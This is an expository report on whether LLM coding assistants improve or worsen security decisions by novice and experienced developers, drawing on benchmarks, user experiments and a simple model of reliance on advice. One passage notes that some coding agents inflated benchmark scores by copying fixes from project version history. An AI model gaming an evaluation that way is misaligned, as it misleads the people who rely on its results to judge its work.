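# Large language model assistance and the quality of security decisions by novice and experienced software developers

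## Security decisions, experience and reliance on advice

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text and source code, that generates text in response to a request. Software developers use assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini, to write, review and explain code and to answer questions about security. GitHub, which sells Copilot, found in a survey that 92% of developers in the United States use AI tools. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* as a reason to study the subject.

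Some of the code that developers write with language model assistants protects sensitive data such as customers' passwords. Researchers have therefore asked whether assistants lead to more secure software, and whether novices gain more or less from them than experienced developers do. Experiments on assistants began only in about 2022, and most of the useful concepts come from much older research on how developers handle security and how people take advice from machines.

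### A registration form

A security decision is any choice by a developer that affects whether someone can attack the software. Suppose a developer is building a registration page for a small website, which stores each visitor's name and password so that the visitor can log in later. The client hasn't mentioned attackers. The developer still has to decide where and how to store the password, and that is a security decision even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

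The easiest way to store a password is in plaintext, exactly as the visitor typed it. Login works, but anyone who gets a copy of the database then has every password in it. A safer program stores a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At each login, the program hashes what the visitor types and compares the two results. MD5, an old hash function, runs so fast that a thief can test huge numbers of guesses against a stolen database. Leaked passwords can supply those guesses, and Jost and colleagues mention a collection of almost ten billion in plaintext that researchers uncovered in 2024. Functions such as bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2 are slow on purpose. A salt, which is a random value that the program adds to each password before hashing, forces the thief to attack every entry separately. Jost and colleagues gave credit for password storage only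 to developers who used both a modern hash function and a salt.

Nothing in ordinary work forces a developer to add a protection such as salting. The program runs without it, and no test fails unless somebody wrote one for it. The program is equally vulnerable whether the developer considered salting and rejected it or had never heard of it. Leaving a protection out is a decision by default, and a large share of security decisions are of this kind. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues argue in their 2026 briefing paper *Insecure by design?* that less experienced developers in particular treat working code as good enough, often because they do not know what else to look for. Their example is a file-upload function written by ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which uploads files correctly but also lets a visitor overwrite other files on the server and upload malicious programs.

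The registration form can go wrong in several other ways that recur throughout the research. Jost and colleagues took theirs mostly from the top of a public ranking of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and leaving out the ones that did not fit a small web application left them with these four:

- SQL injection. The program pastes what the visitor typed straight into a database command (SQL is the language of such commands), so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL in the name field can read or delete other people's records.
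- Cross-site scripting. The program displays the visitor's input on a page without neutralising it. If the "name" is really a piece of code, it runs in the browser of everyone who views that page.
- Cross-site request forgery. The program does not check that a logged-in user meant to send a request, so a hostile website can make the user's browser send one, for instance to delete an entry from the account.
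- Missing input validation. The program accepts input of any length, type or content and passes it on to code that expected something sensible.

### Forums, manuals and 54 Android developers

Developers were pasting in code they had not written long before assistants existed. *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on this practice, first published in 2016. The researchers gave 54 Android developers an unfinished location-tracking app and four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One task, similar to the registration form, was to store the user's login name and password on the phone. A developer could keep the data private to the app, which is secure, or leave it where other apps could read it. The other tasks involved an encrypted connection with a faulty certificate,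 a service that only the same developer's apps should be able to call, and a dial button that did not need a special permission. Each of the four tasks had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. The instructions did not mention security, although two of the tasks hinted at it.

The researchers varied where participants could look for help. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow (a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code), and a third only two books. The last group could use the books and anything on the web. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure answer to every task. They then scored whether the code did what the task asked (functional correctness) and graded only the working solutions for security.

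| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure among them | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51.4% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 65.5% |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 73.0% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 85.7% |

Developers restricted to Stack Overflow completed 67% of their tasks, against 40% for those with the official documentation, but the Stack Overflow group's working code was significantly less secure. The two groups were almost equal in size, and each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group's advantage therefore consisted entirely of insecure solutions, on tasks that the documentation group tended not to finish. These counts suggest a slightly different reading from the usual summary, which is that the forum makes code work and makes it unsafe. The insecure solutions are still a problem, because people ship working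 code but not unfinished code. However, the result is a reason for caution about security scores that cover only working solutions, such as those Jost and colleagues, among others, use for people working with assistants.

The problem came from Stack Overflow, where participants opened 41 relevant threads, 20 of which contained ready-made code. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten discussed the danger. Participants who could choose their sources made more of their visits to the official documentation, but they often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet as time ran short. Glas and colleagues see using assistants as a continuation of this habit, but a more tempting one, because an assistant produces code that already fits the developer's program.

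Few participants were thinking about security. On 79% of tasks nobody mentioned it while thinking aloud, and only four people ever typed "secure" or "security" into a search. In the password task, 16 of the 54 participants mentioned security. Seven of them produced working code, all of it secure. This is weak evidence that remembering security is most of what developers need to write secure code, because seven is a small number and the people who mention security may simply be the ones who know about it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had considered security on 60% of tasks, far more than they had mentioned it on while working, which is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

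### What years of work measure

Fourteen of the 54 participants worked, or had recently worked, as programmers. These professionals finished a median of three tasks, against two for the others. Their working solutions were only slightly more secure, averaging 69% against 66%. The sample of 14 professionals, spread over four groups, is too small to support firm conclusions. The label "professional" is also imprecise, because 89% of all participants were students, so at least eight people were both.

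People who call a developer experienced may be referring to job status, programming experience, security experience or familiarity with assistants. Programming experience is the number of years someone has spent developing software. Security experience is training or work in security, and a developer with 15 years in computer games may have none. Familiarity with assistants also varies separately, since a student may have used one for an entire degree and a senior engineer for a month. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, grouped 15 professional engineers by this kind of experience, based on whether they had entered the profession before, during or after the arrival of assistants. The grouping did not reliably predict how securely they worked, though with 15 people only a very large difference would have shown.

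Developers with programming experience often have no security experience. The 159 developers recruited by Jost and colleagues had a median of five years' programming experience, but 63 of them reported no security experience. The rest had varied security backgrounds. Forty-five participants had taken a security course or training and three held a degree in the subject, but the researchers grouped everyone with any such background into one category for the analysis.

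Years of practice teach developers so little about security, and this must be partly because feedback on security mistakes comes so late. A developer whose login page rejects valid passwords hears about it within the hour, but one whose page stores those passwords with MD5 hears about it only when somebody steals the database, perhaps years later, when someone else is responsible for the page. Developers can therefore repeat the mistake for a decade while their work appears successful.

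Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps developers make better security decisions. In *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, Acar, Stransky and colleagues (2017) gave the same security-related tasks to 307 users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The security and functional correctness of their solutions differed with self-reported years of experience, but not significantly between students and others, between professional developers and others, or by security background. In her dissertation, *Human Factors in Secure Software Development*, Acar (2021) concludes that experience can contribute to better security and that studies of students can reveal something useful about professionals.

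By contrast, Brun, Lin and colleagues found in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (2023) that neither years of programming nor technical skill predicted which developers noticed a security problem. They showed 129 Python developers short programs, most of which called a function with a hidden danger, and asked what the code would do. In one, a standard Python function for reading input also executes whatever the user types, so a visitor can take control of the machine. An earlier experiment with 109 Java developers had the same result. Brun and colleagues wonder whether experienced developers are overconfident and read less carefully, but they did not test this.

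The two results may be compatible. Spotting a trap in a ten-line program depends on knowing about that trap, which years of work do not guarantee. Writing a complete solution also takes general competence, such as finding the right library and getting it to run, and experience probably does build that. Years of work are therefore a weak but still somewhat useful indicator of security knowledge. Security experience does not guarantee secure code either. *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) analysed 94 entries to a secure-programming contest to find out why programmers with a baseline of security experience still make security errors.

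The cut-offs for professional experience add to the confusion. Brun and colleagues counted anyone with more than a year in a professional setting as a professional, but another research group might well call the same person a novice. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (2022) compares six samples of developers because researchers often do not know what to expect from a given pool of participants and so struggle to compare results.

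If experienced developers write safer code than novices when both use an assistant, they might have done so by the same margin without it. Only an experiment that includes both groups, with and without assistance, can show whether the assistant helps one group more. Statisticians call such a difference in benefit an interaction effect, and detecting one generally takes many more participants than detecting an overall benefit.

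### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The vocabulary for describing reliance on a machine's advice comes from aviation, shipping and factory control. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

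In the registration form example, a developer who accepts an assistant's proposal to use MD5 for the passwords is over-relying on it, which means accepting wrong advice. A developer who rejects a proposal to use Argon2 in favour of a familiar but weaker function is under-relying, which means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting Argon2 and rejecting MD5. These definitions depend on whether the advice was right, not on how much thought the developer gave it, so a developer who accepts everything will seem to judge advice well as long as the assistant makes no mistakes.

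Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also play a part. A developer who distrusts an assistant may still paste in its code when a deadline is close. Observing what developers accept is therefore a much better measure of reliance than a questionnaire about trust.

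Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do; overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. A person can have roughly the right level of trust overall but still trust the machine too much on some tasks and too little on others. For example, an assistant might handle password hashing well but routinely omit the check against forged requests. A developer who trusts it equally on both will overtrust it on the second. That developer's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't follow the strengths and weaknesses of particular functions. Acceptance of code is also seldom all or nothing, since developers keep half a suggestion, rename things and rewrite a line. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is usually a matter of degree, but they treat it as a yes-or-no choice to keep the discussion manageable.

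### A better product or better judgement

Suppose two developers submit the registration form, and both have used Argon2 with a salt. The first knows why, while the second asked an assistant for a registration page, got one that happened to use Argon2, saw that it worked and submitted it. The two forms are equally secure. If the assistant had suggested MD5, the first developer would probably have objected and the second would have submitted it.

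Developers can also judge security correctly without producing secure code. In Acar and colleagues' study, one participant with access to Stack Overflow said "I know this is a very bad idea" about a snippet, then used it. Participants with only books or the official documentation could often explain the secure approach correctly, and some outlined it, but they still failed to write code that ran. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, found a similar gap between students' understanding and their solutions.

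People whose passwords are in a database benefit from more secure code whether or not the developer understood it. The developer's judgement matters when the assistant is wrong, when it leaves out something that nobody asked for, or when the developer has to review a colleague's code. A security score, the number of security requirements that a piece of code meets, measures only the code. To study judgement, researchers need other methods, such as including deliberately bad advice to see who rejects it, asking developers for their reasons, or taking the assistant away afterwards. They can also change the task, for example by asking developers to find the flaw in someone else's registration form, which they cannot do just by pasting in a good one. *Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) explored reading and repairing code as alternatives to writing it.

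## How often assistants are wrong, and what follows for novices and experts

How much a developer's judgement matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The most recent figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to several models to compare them. Nobody reviews or corrects the code that the models write for a benchmark, so the results show roughly what a developer would get by accepting everything the assistant wrote.

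### Code that no developer has checked

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, released a test of four models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) on 200 coding tasks. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but that only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. Checkmarx's summary of the test, *The Weather Report*, instead gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code only, which would mean that 20% to 34% of all answers were working and secure. Checkmarx sells tools for finding vulnerabilities and paid for the test, though Kabanov's organisation kept control of the design and the conclusions.

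Kabanov used two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval tests short snippets of code, while SusVibes places the model inside a real open-source project and builds each task around a vulnerability the project once had. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes and tested it on an agent, an assistant that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running the program as it goes. The agent, which used the older Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 11.8% of 186 tasks both correctly and securely. The security company Endor Labs keeps a public ranking on an extended version of SusVibes. Its *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that in March 2026 one agent running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84% for working code and 8% for security, while another running GPT-5.4 scored 63% and 17%. Some agents had raised their scores by looking up the fix in the project's version history, so Endor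 Labs added a check for this.

Researchers chose these tasks because each involves a security decision that is easy to get wrong. Many ordinary requests give the model no opportunity to make a security mistake, so a failure rate of 70% on these tasks does not mean that 70% of all generated code is vulnerable. The rates apply to cases that require a security decision, which are the cases this report is about.

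Kabanov also tried several ways of getting safer code. As Lagonsin reports, a general instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. Telling the model to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Making the model first write a threat model, an account of who might attack the program and how, raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure to 43% to 49%. A separate security review after the coding brought it to 47% to 56%, but used four to five times as much computation. In several cases the model included the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code. A developer who asks an assistant how to protect a form may therefore get better advice than one who asks it to write the form.

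The application security company Veracode has repeated one test since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four flaws. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that does not mention security, and Veracode's scanner checks the result. One of the flaws is log injection, in which a program copies a visitor's input unfiltered into its activity log, so an attacker can forge entries. The average share of secure answers was 55% in the spring update and 56% in July's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). In October, Veracode (2026) announced a rise to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

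That rise is hard to find in the detailed results. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, collected the July and October rates for each flaw and noticed that they do not add up to the headline. With the spring figures beside them, they look like this:

| Share of secure answers | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
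| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four flaws | 49% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Veracode's headline average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Veracode's headline average and its flaw-by-flaw average were six points apart in spring and are now almost twelve apart. Vonk wonders whether the flaws have different numbers of tasks, but Veracode's spring description gives 20 for each, so the two averages should agree unless the design has changed since. Between July and October, the headline average rose by six points and the flaw-by-flaw average by about one. Stronger new models may account for part of the increase, since Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July. The top score is also not much of a record, because Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, not the 68% that Veracode now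 gives as the previous high.

The rates for separate flaws are more useful than an average because they differ so much. A developer building the registration form would usually get sound cryptography and a safe database command from these models, but also a page open to cross-site scripting. Veracode attributes the difference to the kind of thinking required, since avoiding a weak cipher means recognising a familiar pattern, while preventing log injection means following a piece of input through the whole program.

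### Deployed applications and their unknown authors

Benchmarks don't show what happens when people put generated code on the internet. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied applications made by vibe coding, in which a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes it. They collected 9,041 open-source projects made with the agents Claude Code and Lovable, found 984 publicly reachable web applications among them, and randomly sampled 200. Auditing agents searched each sampled application for vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining candidate and kept it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

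Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and 1,186 vulnerabilities were found altogether. About two-thirds were of high or critical severity. The most common kind, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, in which the application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something.

These figures do not show that the agents made anything less secure. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of similar applications that people had written themselves, and someone who needs an agent to build a website might have built a worse one alone, or none. The researchers also had no information about the developers' experience. They worked from public code and its history, and kept only projects in which the agent had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the recorded changes. This rule probably removed many projects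 in which a capable developer had rewritten the agent's work. Most data of this kind also lack information about experience, because benchmarks involve no developer and code repositories seldom record how long their owners have programmed.

Deng and colleagues produced some indirect evidence on developer experience. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short, non-expert request to the model GPT-5.6-Terra, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. With a detailed request containing technical instructions, which they call the professional prompt, it returned in 45.7%. When they added to the short request that the code should be ready for production, the rate fell to 11.0%. They attribute the professional prompt's higher rate to the agent following detailed instructions literally, with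 less room for its own judgement about security.

No experienced developers took part, so the professional prompt is only the researchers' idea of how they write prompts. If it is accurate, experienced developers may get worse code from the same assistant than novices do, and would need their experience just to bring that code up to the same quality.

### The gain from advice

Error rates alone do not determine who benefits from an assistant. A model that is secure 40% of the time is an improvement for a developer who would otherwise be secure 20% of the time, and a danger to one who would manage 70%. A small formula makes this precise. It needs four quantities, all of them probabilities between 0 and 1:

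- b is the chance that the developer makes a secure decision unaided.
- m is the chance that the assistant's advice is secure.
- g is the chance that the developer accepts good advice.
- w is the chance that the developer accepts wrong advice.

Suppose that a developer who rejects the advice falls back on their own ability, b. If the advice is good, the developer either accepts it, and the decision is secure, or rejects it and is still right with probability b. If the advice is wrong, accepting it makes the decision insecure, and rejecting it again leaves a chance of b. The chance of a secure decision with the assistant is therefore

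m·[g + (1−g)·b] + (1−m)·(1−w)·b

Subtracting b, the chance without the assistant, leaves the gain:

gain = m·g·(1−b) − (1−m)·w·b

The first term covers decisions where the developer would have been wrong alone but took good advice from the assistant. The second covers decisions where the developer would have been right alone but took wrong advice. A novice is often wrong alone, so good advice can correct many of their decisions and wrong advice can spoil few. The opposite is true of an expert, defined here as a developer with a high b.

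The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose b is 0.2 for the novice and 0.7 for the expert, and 40% of the advice is secure, so m = 0.4. If both accept all the advice, g and w are both 1. The novice's gain is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20, and the expert's is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.30. If the expert instead accepts 90% of the good advice and 20% of the wrong advice, the assistant corrects 0.108 of the expert's decisions and makes 0.084 of them insecure, for a net gain of about 0.02.

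The table repeats the calculation for a much better model, with m = 0.9, and adds a novice who is as selective as the expert. Each cell gives the chance of a secure decision with the assistant, followed by the gain.

| Constructed example | Unaided | m = 0.4 | m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, accepts everything | 0.20 | 0.40 (+0.20) | 0.90 (+0.70) |
| Novice, selective | 0.20 | 0.46 (+0.26) | 0.84 (+0.64) |
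| Expert, accepts everything | 0.70 | 0.40 (−0.30) | 0.90 (+0.20) |
| Expert, selective | 0.70 | 0.72 (+0.02) | 0.93 (+0.23) |

Developers who accept everything all end up at m, whatever they knew beforehand. With g and w both equal to 1, the formula reduces to m − b. The novice's code goes from 20% secure to 40%, or to 90% with the better model, but the novice's judgement has not improved, and without the assistant the figure would return to 20%. With either model, the novice gains 50 percentage points more than an expert who accepts everything, because the novice started 50 points lower. An experiment could therefore find that novices gain much more than experts, and the difference would be real but reflect only the novices' lower starting point.

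Selectiveness helps the expert a good deal when the model is poor, because the expert can rely on their own judgment instead. With m = 0.4, it is worth 0.32 to the expert and only 0.06 to the novice. Even so, setting the gain to zero shows that this expert breaks even only by accepting good advice at 3.5 times the rate of wrong advice. An expert who accepted 90% of the good advice and 30% of the wrong advice would be judging far better than chance but would still do slightly worse with the assistant than without it.

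With the better model, being selective lowers the novice's chance of a secure decision from 0.90 to 0.84. The selective novice rejects a tenth of the good advice and is usually wrong without it, while there is hardly any wrong advice to catch. A novice with a reliable assistant can therefore get a higher security score by accepting its advice uncritically. A researcher who treated high scores as evidence of good judgement would then wrongly rate the uncritical novice's judgement above the selective one's.

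### What better models would change

A rise in model quality, m, helps developers in proportion to how much of the assistant's output they accept. In the constructed example, each extra point of m adds a full point for the novice who accepts everything and 0.41 points for the selective expert. Results for novices should therefore go out of date fastest. An experiment with a weak model might show that the assistant hurts experts and helps novices a little, while a repeat with a strong model might show that it helps everybody, novices most, even if neither group changes its behavior.

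Better models also make judgement harder to observe. A participant who makes ten decisions receives wrong advice about six times if m = 0.4 but only about once if m = 0.9, so researchers have fewer chances to see how people respond to it. Unless they plant bad advice, researchers studying the better model can infer almost nothing about w from a good average score.

Complacency would also do less harm on average with a better model. Vonk worries that reviewers will check less carefully once the familiar mistakes have gone. If the selective expert stopped checking and accepted all wrong advice, the loss would be 0.34 with m = 0.4 but less than 0.06 with m = 0.9. The average may be the wrong measure, though, because a single remaining flaw can expose an entire database.

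For now, m depends mainly on the flaw. With Veracode's October rates and the same constructed values of b, an expert who accepts everything would gain about 0.17 on cryptography and lose 0.52 on cross-site scripting, while a novice who does so would gain 0.67 and lose 0.02, respectively. The developers and models are the same in both cases, so an experiment's choice of tasks could determine whether assistants seem to help or harm experienced developers. Newer or larger models may not fix the weak spots soon. Results for log injection have barely changed in Veracode's series, and in Deng and colleagues' repeated tasks the flaw returned in 39.5% of runs with the weakest of three related models, 25.7% with the middle one and 26.2% with the strongest.

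### When developers and models make the same mistakes

The formula uses the same b whether the advice is right or wrong, which assumes that developer and model err independently. That is doubtful, because models learn from code that people wrote, including its mistakes. Veracode suspects that models do so badly in Java, where only 29% of answers were secure in spring, because public repositories contain old, insecure Java code. It also points out that following data through a program, where models fail most, is difficult for people too. An assistant may therefore be least reliable on the decisions where the developer most needs help.

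Evidence from deployed applications fits this only loosely. Deng and colleagues traced 658 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their sample to security rules that the request did not state and the agent did not apply, such as hashing passwords before storing them, and they describe gaps in both users' and agents' knowledge. However, the sample excludes flaws that users noticed and fixed before deployment, so it would contain many shared mistakes even if people and models erred independently.

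Dropping the assumption that the developer's and the model's errors are independent requires splitting b in two. Let b₁ be the developer's chance of being right unaided when the model's advice is good, and b₀ the same chance when the advice is wrong. The gain becomes m·g·(1−b₁) − (1−m)·w·b₀. Suppose the selective expert is still right 70% of the time overall, but 90% where the model is right and about 57% where it is wrong. With m = 0.4, the gain of 0.02 turns into a loss of 0.03, because most of the good advice concerns decisions the expert would have got right anyway. If instead the expert is strong where the model is weak, with b₁ = 0.4 and b₀ = 0.9, the gain rises to 0.11. For developers who accept everything, the gain is still m − b, so the conclusion that a novice's code can improve without any improvement in judgement does not depend on independent errors.

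Another assumption is that accepting advice is unrelated to what the developer would have done alone. In reality, someone who knows why MD5 is unsafe for passwords will usually reject it, and someone who accepts it would often have picked something equally weak. Wrong advice therefore does less damage than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, where the selective expert accepts wrong advice only on decisions they would have got wrong anyway, the loss of 0.084 disappears and the net gain rises from 0.024 to 0.108. Good advice also helps less than the formula suggests, because developers who recognise Argon2 as a sound choice tend to be those who would have used it unprompted.

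The gain from advice is the share of decisions it changes from insecure to secure, minus the share it changes from secure to insecure, whether or not any of these assumptions hold. Researchers can measure both shares directly by asking developers to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but developers who have done so may defend their answer more stubbornly than they would in ordinary work.

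Finally, m may not be the same for everyone, because it can depend on how a developer phrases the request. On those 70 tasks in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the agent avoided the old flaw 74% of the time after a short request, 54% after the detailed technical one and 89% after the request for production-ready code. An expert with b = 0.7 who accepted everything would gain 0.04, lose 0.16 or gain 0.19, depending only on which request they used.

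### Testing for a difference by experience

Suppose researchers test whether an assistant helps novices more than experts. They recruit 120 of each, let half of each group use the assistant, and ask every participant to make one security decision. In this hypothetical example, 24 of the 60 novices without the assistant choose securely, compared with 36 of the 60 with it. Among the experts, 36 of 60 choose securely without the assistant and 41 of 60 with it.

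The novices' gain of 20 percentage points is statistically significant, since a gain that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the assistant had no effect. The experts' gain of 8 points is not significant, but this does not show that the assistant helps only novices. The two gains differ by about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points in the experts' favour to 36 points in the novices', so the data are compatible with the assistant helping experts just as much.

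The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in their 2006 paper *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. A significant result means that an effect is probably not zero. A nonsignificant result does not mean that the effect is zero, since the group may just have been small. This is a particular danger in research on developers, because students are easy to recruit and professionals are expensive. A study with 100 students and 20 professionals could easily find a significant gain only among the students even if both groups gained equally.

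To show that novices and experts gain different amounts, researchers need to test the interaction effect, which means comparing the two groups' gains in a single analysis. Suppose N participants are divided equally among the four combinations of group and condition, and let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. Researchers estimate the overall gain by comparing one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 2σ/√N. They estimate the interaction by combining four averages, each based on a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of N, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of the same size.

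For a yes-or-no decision, σ is at most 0.5. The table uses that value and shows roughly how many participants a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| True size of the effect | To detect an overall gain | To detect a difference in gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percentage points | 50 | 200 |
| 20 percentage points | 200 | 800 |
| 10 percentage points | 800 | 3,100 |

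A difference between groups is often smaller than the overall gain. If it is half as large, detecting it takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the overall gain, as the table shows for a gain of 20 points and a difference of 10. The difference is larger than the overall effect when the assistant helps one group and harms the other. In the constructed example with m = 0.4 and full acceptance, the novice's gain and the expert's loss are 50 points apart, and a study could detect that difference with about 125 people. The average over both groups is a loss of 5 points, so researchers who looked only at the average would probably report that the assistant made no difference. If the experts are selective, the two gains are about 18 points apart, and the study needs around 1,000 people.

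Unequal groups further raise the required number of participants. When only a quarter of them are experts, a study needs about a third more people. Giving each person several decisions lowers the number, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions resemble each other. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a study needs 37% of the original number, compared with 10% if the decisions were uncorrelated. Researchers can also have everyone work both with and without the assistant, which removes much of the variation between people, but participants may apply what they learned from the assistant to the unaided tasks.

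Even in a well-powered test, which group benefits more can depend on the measure. Suppose that an assistant raises the share of secure decisions from 20% to 40% among novices and from 70% to 88% among experts. Novices gain more percentage points, 20 against 18, but experts eliminate 60% of their insecure decisions while novices eliminate only a quarter. Researchers should therefore choose a measure before they see the data. Percentage points are closer to what matters to the people whose passwords are in the database, but they favour novices because someone who starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points.

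Few experiments on developers and assistants come near the sample sizes in the table. Jost and colleagues recruited 159 developers. Divided evenly among four such cells, that sample would be enough to detect a difference in gain of about 44 percentage points on a single yes-or-no decision. A score that combines several decisions can detect smaller differences.

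## The first controlled experiments, 2022 to 2024

Three early experiments compared the security of code that people wrote with and without an assistant. All three used assistants based on OpenAI's Codex, an early family of code models that much stronger models have since replaced. The results are therefore weak evidence about current assistants, but people still cite them. The results also seemed to conflict: one experiment found that the assistant made code less secure, another found little difference, and the third reported a benefit on a harder task.

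### Five short tasks

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, recruited students at two American universities and a few professional programmers. Of the 47 people in the analysis, 33 could use an assistant built on the model codex-davinci-002 and 14 could not. Both groups had two hours and could search the web. The assistant ran in a separate window, where participants typed a request and could copy the answer into their program. The table shows how many people in each group wrote a secure answer, according to the revised 2023 version of the paper.

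| Task | With assistant (33 people) | Without (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% (7) | 43% (6) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% (1) | 21% (3) |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% (4) | 29% (4) |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% (12) | 50% (7) |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% (7) | 14% (2) |

The assisted group did worse on the first four tasks. In the file task, the program had to refuse any file outside the "/safedir" directory. The assistant's code often checked only that the file's path began with that name, which an attacker can bypass with a path that leads back out of the directory. Participants who wrote secure code tended to know about the problem already or to find it on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched the web less.

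The clearest result is for encryption, where 17 of the 33 participants with the assistant wrote insecure code, such as an easily broken cipher, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. The p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference) was 0.017.

The other results are weaker. The paper reports a p-value of 0.039 for the signing task, but only one answer in one group and three in the other were secure. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.07. For the database task, the paper's text reports that 36% of answers with the assistant and 7% without it were open to SQL injection, a significant difference. However, its table gives 21% for the group without the assistant, and only that number is consistent with the rest of the table. The 7% matches an earlier version of the paper. With 21%, the p-value is about 0.3,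 so the difference is no longer significant.

The group without the assistant was also more experienced, with a median of six years of programming compared with four in the group that had it. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for years of programming, student status and whether participants had taken a security class, the assistant's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The assistant probably did make these participants' code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests.

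### Confidence, copying and prompts

Perry and colleagues were also the first to report that people with an assistant are more likely to believe their code is secure. Participants rated how far they agreed that they had solved each task securely. The assisted group's average rating was higher on all five tasks, including the four on which it did worse. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without, but the second figure comes from only two people. The consistent direction across tasks is better evidence than the gap on any one task. The finding may not carry over to other assistants, since Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, found that Copilot had no significant effect on how professionals rated the security of their own code.

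Assisted participants who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones did. On the file task, their average trust ratings were 1.5 and 4.0, respectively. Distrust may have made people check more carefully, but they gave these ratings after finishing the tasks, so some may have lost trust because they had found a mistake in the assistant's output.

Participants with security experience copied a smaller share of the assistant's outputs than those without it on the encryption task (9.2% against 22.4%) and the database task (6.7% against 25.3%). The two groups copied at about the same rate on the signing and file tasks, and nobody copied anything on the C task. The experienced group probably had only about ten people, the number of assisted participants who had taken a security class. The figures also don't separate good output from bad, so participants who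 copied little may have rejected only flawed output or may have rejected sound advice too, which would be under-reliance.

Participants significantly edited the assistant's output in 87% of secure answers. Those who wrote secure code often gave the assistant some code to start from, such as the first line of a function or a helper function. Many participants used the assistant's last answer as their next prompt, but this was much less common among those who wrote secure code.

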